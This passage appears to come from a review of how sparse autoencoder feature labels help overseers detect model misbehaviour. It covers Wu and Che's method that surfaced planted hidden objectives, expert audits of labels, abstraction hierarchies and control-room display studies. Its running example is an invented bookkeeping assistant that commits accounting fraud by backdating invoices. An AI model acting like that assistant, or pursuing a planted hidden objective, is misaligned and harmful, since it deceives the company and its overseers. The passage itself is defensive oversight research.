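Wu and Che try to reduce the number of features an investigator has to consider. They train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on several models together and label its features once. For a new model, they train a second SAE on only the part of its activations that the shared SAE cannot reconstruct. This should mostly remove the features the new model has in common with the others, leaving the unusual ones.

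Researchers tested the method by training two models to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six test runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first among the second SAE's features. The researchers compared the method with two more conventional methods on one of the models, and neither of those found the planted objectives. Intervening on the mechanism also eliminated the planted behaviour without affecting responses to the control prompts.

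If the right feature is at the top of the list, an overseer will probably open it even if its label is vague. The label then matters more for confirming what the feature does than for finding it. Wu and Che treat automatic labels as hypotheses and check them with new examples, altered prompts and interventions. Their test measured where the feature ranked but didn't measure whether a person would have recognised it from its label.

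The method also found an unplanned group of features in the open model Qwen2.5, which Wu and Che describe as concerning political framing. The features cover restrictions under emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments for giving individual rights less weight. An overseer could tell from the label "political framing" that these features belong together, but would need the narrower descriptions to see why someone might be worried about them.

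### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues tested DECODE with three interpretability researchers, who read SAE labels and looked for errors in them and in the features, rather than in the model's behaviour. Each researcher spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 features of one dictionary. They could mark a feature as well explained or assign it to one of four kinds of failure. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, usually taking about a minute or less for each, and software extended these judgements to the remaining features.

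To evaluate the results, a member of the research team and a language model prepared reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The researchers acknowledge that these answers reflect the team member's reading of the categories, not an independent truth. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the five categories.

| Who sorted the features | Average F1 |
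|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with software extending the judgements | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, counting only features sorted by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| All three experts together | 0.62 |

Combining the experts' work helped mainly because someone had then examined every feature in the reference set, so the software's less reliable guesses no longer affected the result. Overseers should therefore be wary of judgements that software has extrapolated from a small sample.

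A single expert's overall score was barely better than that of automatic scoring, but the mistakes were different. Automatic scoring identified only 10% of the features that activated on examples with no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% of them. However, the experts accepted only 55% to 75% of the features that were well explained, compared with 84% for automatic scoring. Rejecting some good labels is probably worth it for an overseer who wants to avoid false reassurance.

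A correct label can mislead its reader. One expert read a feature's description, "missing", before looking at the examples, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate. A closer look showed that the feature did respond to missing things, but in phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert had read "missing" too narrowly, and later reversed two other judgements in a similar way. The other two experts worked out a pattern from the examples before reading the descriptions and did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend showing the evidence first, which agrees with Rosch's finding that a name creates expectations.

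Another error could not be seen from any single label. One feature had the accurate label "references to 'state'", while another activated on other words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static". An expert noticed that the boundary between the two features was arbitrary only by comparing their examples side by side. Making either label broader or narrower would not have revealed this.

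The "missed context" category is the most relevant to how general or specific labels should be, because a label that leaves out shared context is often too general. The experts each placed only two or three features in this category by hand. After the software extended their judgements, the totals were 731, 243 and 590. We can't tell from this study how often labels are too general, because the examples are so few and the totals differ so much. Also, none of the experts was trying to find out whether the model was misbehaving.

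## Combining levels and choosing among them by task

An overseer can move between general and specific labels. A display could file "backdated supplier invoices" under "accounting fraud" and "accounting fraud" under "dishonesty", and let the overseer open and close the levels like folders. Rasmussen and Lind (1981) proposed a similar idea for industrial plants in *Coping with complexity*. Computers would combine a plant's measurements into information at several levels of abstraction, to help operators during a disturbance.

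Overseers ask different questions, which is one reason to offer labels at several levels. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions people ask about an image classifier. Details such as blue eyes help answer "Why husky?", while "Why dog?" is answered by what dogs have in common. Fur texture may answer "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" because it differs between the two breeds, but it does little to explain why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. Likewise, an overseer who asks whether a conversation involves fraud needs a broader label than one who asks why a feature activated on one redated invoice and not on another. The paper's proposed metrics measure whether an explanation reflects the model, not whether it helps the reader.

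### Adding probabilities up a human hierarchy

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, use several levels at once to judge a model's mistakes. They compare the model's behaviour with a hierarchy that people already use, in three steps:

1. Take a graph of human concepts in which each concept links to the broader ones above it. A concept may have several parents, but the links never form a loop.
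2. Match each of the model's possible answers to a concept in the graph.
3. For each input, give every concept the probability that the model assigns to it, then add these probabilities upward from specific to general.

Suppose a model that sorts incident reports assigns one report probabilities of 40% for "backdated invoice", 30% for "invented sale", 20% for "hidden loan" and 10% for "late reply". No specific label reaches 50%, but the first three are all kinds of accounting fraud, so the broader label "accounting fraud" gets 90%.

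Boggust and colleagues define three metrics on these sums. Abstraction match measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where v is each concept's value. Entropy is zero when one concept has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The metric is the average, over all inputs, of

H(specific level) − H(general level)

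Three of their pictures show why this is useful. The model split its probability roughly 60/20/20 each time, so its answers looked equally uncertain. The table assumes an exact split and, for the second picture, that "shark" had the 60%. Entropy is in bits.

| Where the probability went | Entropy among classes | Entropy one level up | Abstraction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
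| Shark, whale and dolphin | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Classes from three unrelated groups | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

The first confusion is harmless if people only need to know that the picture shows a tree. The second arises partly because the hierarchy groups sharks with fish and the other two with mammals, a distinction that is hard to see in a tiny picture. The third suggests that the model has learned something people would not expect, for instance that elephants and mushrooms belong together because both are grey.

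Concept co-confusion measures how often the model is uncertain between two concepts. It is the entropy of their two values, summed over all inputs and divided by the maximum possible total. On one input, values of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.47. A concept always scores high with its ancestors, so the interesting pairs are those not connected in the graph.

Subgraph preference compares two regions of the graph, such as all the answers more specific than "journalist" and all the more general ones. It is the share of inputs on which the highest value in the first region exceeds the highest value in the second.

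### Image errors, occupations and clinical codes

Boggust and colleagues first analysed an image classifier themselves. It chose among 100 classes, which its training dataset arranges in 20 groups, and was right 67.7% of the time. The model settled on one class or one group in nearly half of its decisions, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. Most of its mistakes were therefore not confusions between similar classes. Pictures of people were an exception, because 74% of the uncertainty between "boy", "girl", "man", "woman" and "baby" disappeared when these classes were combined into "people".

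Whether a model's confusion between two categories counts as harmless depends on the hierarchy. If the hierarchy grouped fraudulently backdated invoices with honestly reissued ones under "changed invoices", confusion between the two would look harmless, just as a single label for both would hide the difference.

The other two studies involved seven experts. In one, three language-model researchers examined how specific a model's answers are when it fills in someone's occupation or a place. The usual test compares one specific answer with one general one. With WordNet, the database of English words that Hollink and colleagues also used, the occupation test was expanded to over 1,500 concepts at nine levels. In one case the model named the wrong profession for a composer but put all of its probability on kinds of artist. The researchers also found that the model unexpectedly confused some occupations,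 such as lawyers with painters, and they suspected this came from the training data.

The extra levels changed the result. When comparing one specific answer with one general answer, the larger version of BERT ranked the specific one higher in 72% of occupation prompts, 42% of location prompts and 57% of birthplace prompts. When Boggust and colleagues compared the specific answer and all those below it with all those above it, the figures rose to 82%, 97% and nearly 100%. The model also ranked some wrong answer above every correct one, at any level, in at least 73% of prompts for each task. This comparison is harsh, because there are many more wrong occupations than correct ones and the largest value in a bigger set tends to be higher.

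As a remedy, one researcher suggested choosing the most specific concept whose summed probability passes a threshold, which would suit automated labelling. With a threshold of 80%, the model that sorts incident reports would answer "accounting fraud" instead of guessing "backdated invoice". The study did not test this. Its language models were also old and small by current standards, so the exact preferences may not hold for the models that write labels now.

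The last study shows people moving between levels. Four specialists in clinical coding (assigning standard codes to patients' diseases and procedures) examined 3,372 hospital records through a hierarchy of 21,116 codes at seven levels. Each concept's value was the number of codes under it. The specialists started with the four broadest groups, which looked normal. One level down, they saw many codes for heart disease and diabetes but few for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on these records might do badly in a maternity clinic. At the level of single codes, they found too many marked "other" or "unspecified", which good coders try to avoid.

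No single level would have revealed both problems. But the interviews lasted at most an hour, and nobody compared the method with another, so the study doesn't show that experts find more problems this way. The method is also applied to a model's answers, not its features. Boggust and colleagues suggest extending it to what happens inside the model, but feature activations are not probabilities. A fraud feature and a courtesy feature can both be rightly active on the same polite email, and activation across both would not mean the model was confused.

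### Levels of purpose in control rooms

Process control, the work of running plants such as power stations, provides better evidence that several levels help people find faults. *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management* (Rasmussen, 1985) described an operator's knowledge of a complex system as a hierarchy of levels. *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (Lorin, 2022) explains the five levels using a car's accelerator as an example. The last column applies these levels to the invented bookkeeping assistant.

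| Level | Accelerator | Bookkeeping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | make the car go faster | make this year's profit look higher |
| Abstract function | carry power to the wheels | move a cost into the previous year |
| General function | turn stored energy into motion | put a false date on a record |
| Physical function | an electric motor | an email asking for a reissued invoice |
| Physical form | the motor's size, position and materials | the exact words of the email |

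These levels run from purposes to physical parts, not from general to specific categories. Zhuang and Lingnau distinguish this ordering, by goals and means, from an ordering by kinds. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, explain that the level above any given level gives the reason for it, and the level below gives the method. For example, when the assistant puts a false date on a record, the reason is to move a cost and the method is writing to the supplier. Results from control rooms therefore support showing an overseer several levels of description, but they are not direct evidence for choosing between a general label such as "dishonesty" and a specific one such as "accounting fraud".

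Vicente and Rasmussen criticise control rooms that have one dial for each sensor and leave the operator to work out what the readings mean together. They compare this to tying a shoe with two robot arms while watching 15 meters that show the positions of the arms, laces and shoe in three dimensions. The meters show everything needed, but it would be very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped. A list of feature activations, in much the same way, leaves the overseer to work out what the activations mean together.

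Vicente found no earlier experiment comparing a display built on Rasmussen's hierarchy with another kind, and ran one (*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, 1991). *Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) reports it in detail. The task used a simulated plant in which pumps, valves and heaters supply two tanks with water at set temperatures. One display showed 16 physical variables, such as valve settings and water levels. The other showed these plus 18 functional variables, such as the flow of water and energy into each tank.

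The addition could make a leak easier to detect. With the physical display, a person has to work out from the pumps and valves how much water should be entering the tank before they can tell that the level is too low. The fuller display lets them compare the inflow, the outflow and the change in level directly.

Twelve graduate students of mechanical or nuclear engineering and twelve participants with no scientific training used both displays. They watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds, some normal, some with a fault and some scrambled so that they broke the laws of physics. Then they recalled the final readings and diagnosed what had happened. The table shows how many participants made better, worse or equally good diagnoses with the fuller display.

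| What participants had to tell apart | Engineers: better, worse, same | Others: better, worse, same |
|---|---|---|
| Real and scrambled behaviour | 9, 2, 1 | 7, 2, 3 |
| Normal, faulty and scrambled behaviour | 9, 0, 3 | 6, 5, 1 |
| The exact kind of event | 11, 0, 1 | 7, 4, 1 |

The fuller display reliably improved diagnosis overall. Statistical tests give conflicting results on whether the engineers gained more, but the benefit among the others was not reliable. People may need to know how a system should work to use its functional level, and an overseer who doesn't know why anyone would move a cost between years may gain little from a label about profit.

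Two later studies came closer to real work. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008), six licensed crews ran a full simulator of a nuclear plant with three kinds of display, one of them based on Rasmussen's levels. That display clearly helped only when crews were watching the plant before the first alarm, in scenarios that no written procedure covered. Theory predicted that it would also help after the alarm, but it made little difference then. An overseer looking for misbehaviour that nobody has described is in a similar position to these crews before the alarm.

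*Ecological interface design and computer network management* reports a similar comparison on a simulated university network with 220 nodes. People who saw functional as well as physical information detected faults faster overall. When faults were frequent, these people also detected more of them and diagnosed them more accurately.

The displays in these experiments differed in more than the levels they showed. Vicente's fuller display also had new graphics, including a funnel shape that leans when more water leaves a tank than enters it. Some of the benefit may have come from these graphics rather than from the levels.

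### Four searches of one dictionary

An example with invented numbers shows how much time combining levels could save. A dictionary contains 20 problem features (features an overseer would want to know about), all concerning dishonesty. Opening a feature and checking its examples takes two minutes.

The overseer could open everything under "dishonesty", open everything under "accounting fraud", or guess some narrow terms and open what they return. A fourth option is to search for "accounting fraud", read the narrow labels of the 60 results at five seconds each, and open only the 25 that look suspicious. The overseer then uses the middle-level label to find results and the narrow labels to choose which ones to check.

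| Search | Features opened | Problems found | Minutes | Minutes per problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dishonesty" | 400 | 20 | 800 | 40 |
| "Accounting fraud" | 60 | 18 | 120 | 6.7 |
| Guessed narrow terms | 20 | 8 | 40 | 5.0 |
| "Accounting fraud", then narrow labels | 25 | 17 | 55 | 3.2 |

The combined search finds the most per minute, but this ranking ignores the cost of a missed problem. If each miss costs as much as m minutes of the overseer's time, the four searches cost 800, 120 + 2m, 40 + 12m and 55 + 3m. The cheapest one then depends on m:

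| Cost of missing one problem | Cheapest search |
|---|---|
| Under 1.7 minutes | guessed narrow terms |
| 1.7 to 65 minutes | "accounting fraud", then narrow labels |
| 65 to 340 minutes | "accounting fraud", opening everything |
| Over 340 minutes | "dishonesty" |

A company might well spend more than 340 minutes (just under six hours) to avoid missing a fraud. By that standard the broadest search is best, if the overseer stays alert for more than 13 hours. If tiredness made them overlook three problems, they would find 17, as many as the combined search finds in under an hour.

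The overseer can also do the searches in sequence, using the levels to choose what to open first without excluding anything. After the combined search, opening the other 35 results for "accounting fraud" takes 70 minutes and finds one more problem. Opening the remaining 340 features under "dishonesty" takes 680 minutes and finds the last two. The total is 805 minutes, only five more than opening all 400 in no particular order, and the overseer finds the first 17 problems in the first 55 minutes.

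### Extra reading, tidy trees and shared branches

Showing labels at several levels gives overseers more to read. Vicente's participants remembered the physical variables less accurately with the fuller display, probably because they had to divide their attention among 34 variables instead of 16. They still diagnosed the plant better, and how well they did so was more closely related to their memory for the functional variables than for the physical ones. A display of labels could reduce the reading by hiding the narrow ones until the overseer asks for them. In the invented search, reading 60 narrow labels took five minutes and saved 70 minutes of opening features.

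A neat tree of labels can also make overseers too confident. An overseer who sees "accounting fraud" above a row of narrower labels may assume that the list is complete and that the broad feature is active whenever a narrow one is, which is often false for SAE features. The grouping can be arbitrary too. In the hierarchy of picture classes, every group must have exactly five members, so vehicles are split into two groups with no meaningful difference between them.

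Software can avoid relying on the broad feature by treating "accounting fraud" as a heading and marking it active whenever any feature under it is active. This works only if the features are filed under the right headings. The feature for invented sales that was labelled "sales to new customers" would probably be filed under customers. Misleading narrow labels would also make the combined search worse. If they led the overseer to open only 18 features and find 10 problems, the search would take 41 minutes, and opening all 60 results would be better once missing a problem was as bad as losing more than about 10 minutes, instead of 65.

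The clinical codes suggest another weak point in a tree of features. The tree would probably need a category such as "other dishonesty", and a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of would likely be placed there. The specialists treated heavy use of "unspecified" codes as a sign that something was wrong, and the World Health Organization made its codes more specific in the next edition. Overseers could likewise examine the leftover category early and split it when it grows.

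A hidden loan can be both accounting fraud and deception of the bank, but a tree with one parent per label forces someone to choose between them. Boggust and colleagues' graph allows several parents, but their published procedure adds each concept's value to every parent, which can count the same concept twice at higher levels. If "hidden loan" has 20% and both of its parents fall under "dishonesty", the loan contributes 40% to "dishonesty". The total for a level can then exceed 100%, and its entropy no longer measures uncertainty correctly. Counting each specific concept once for each ancestor would fix this.

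Vicente and Rasmussen's hierarchy also lets one means serve several ends, so shared branches need not make a display unusable. The same feature can appear under both headings with the same number, so that the overseer recognises it and doesn't count it as evidence twice. Links could also have different strengths. Boggust and colleagues point out that their graph treats membership as all or nothing, while people consider a schnauzer a better example of a dog than a wolf. A weak link between "polite requests to delay a disclosure" and "accounting fraud" would keep the feature in the results for fraud and show the overseer that many of its examples may be innocent.
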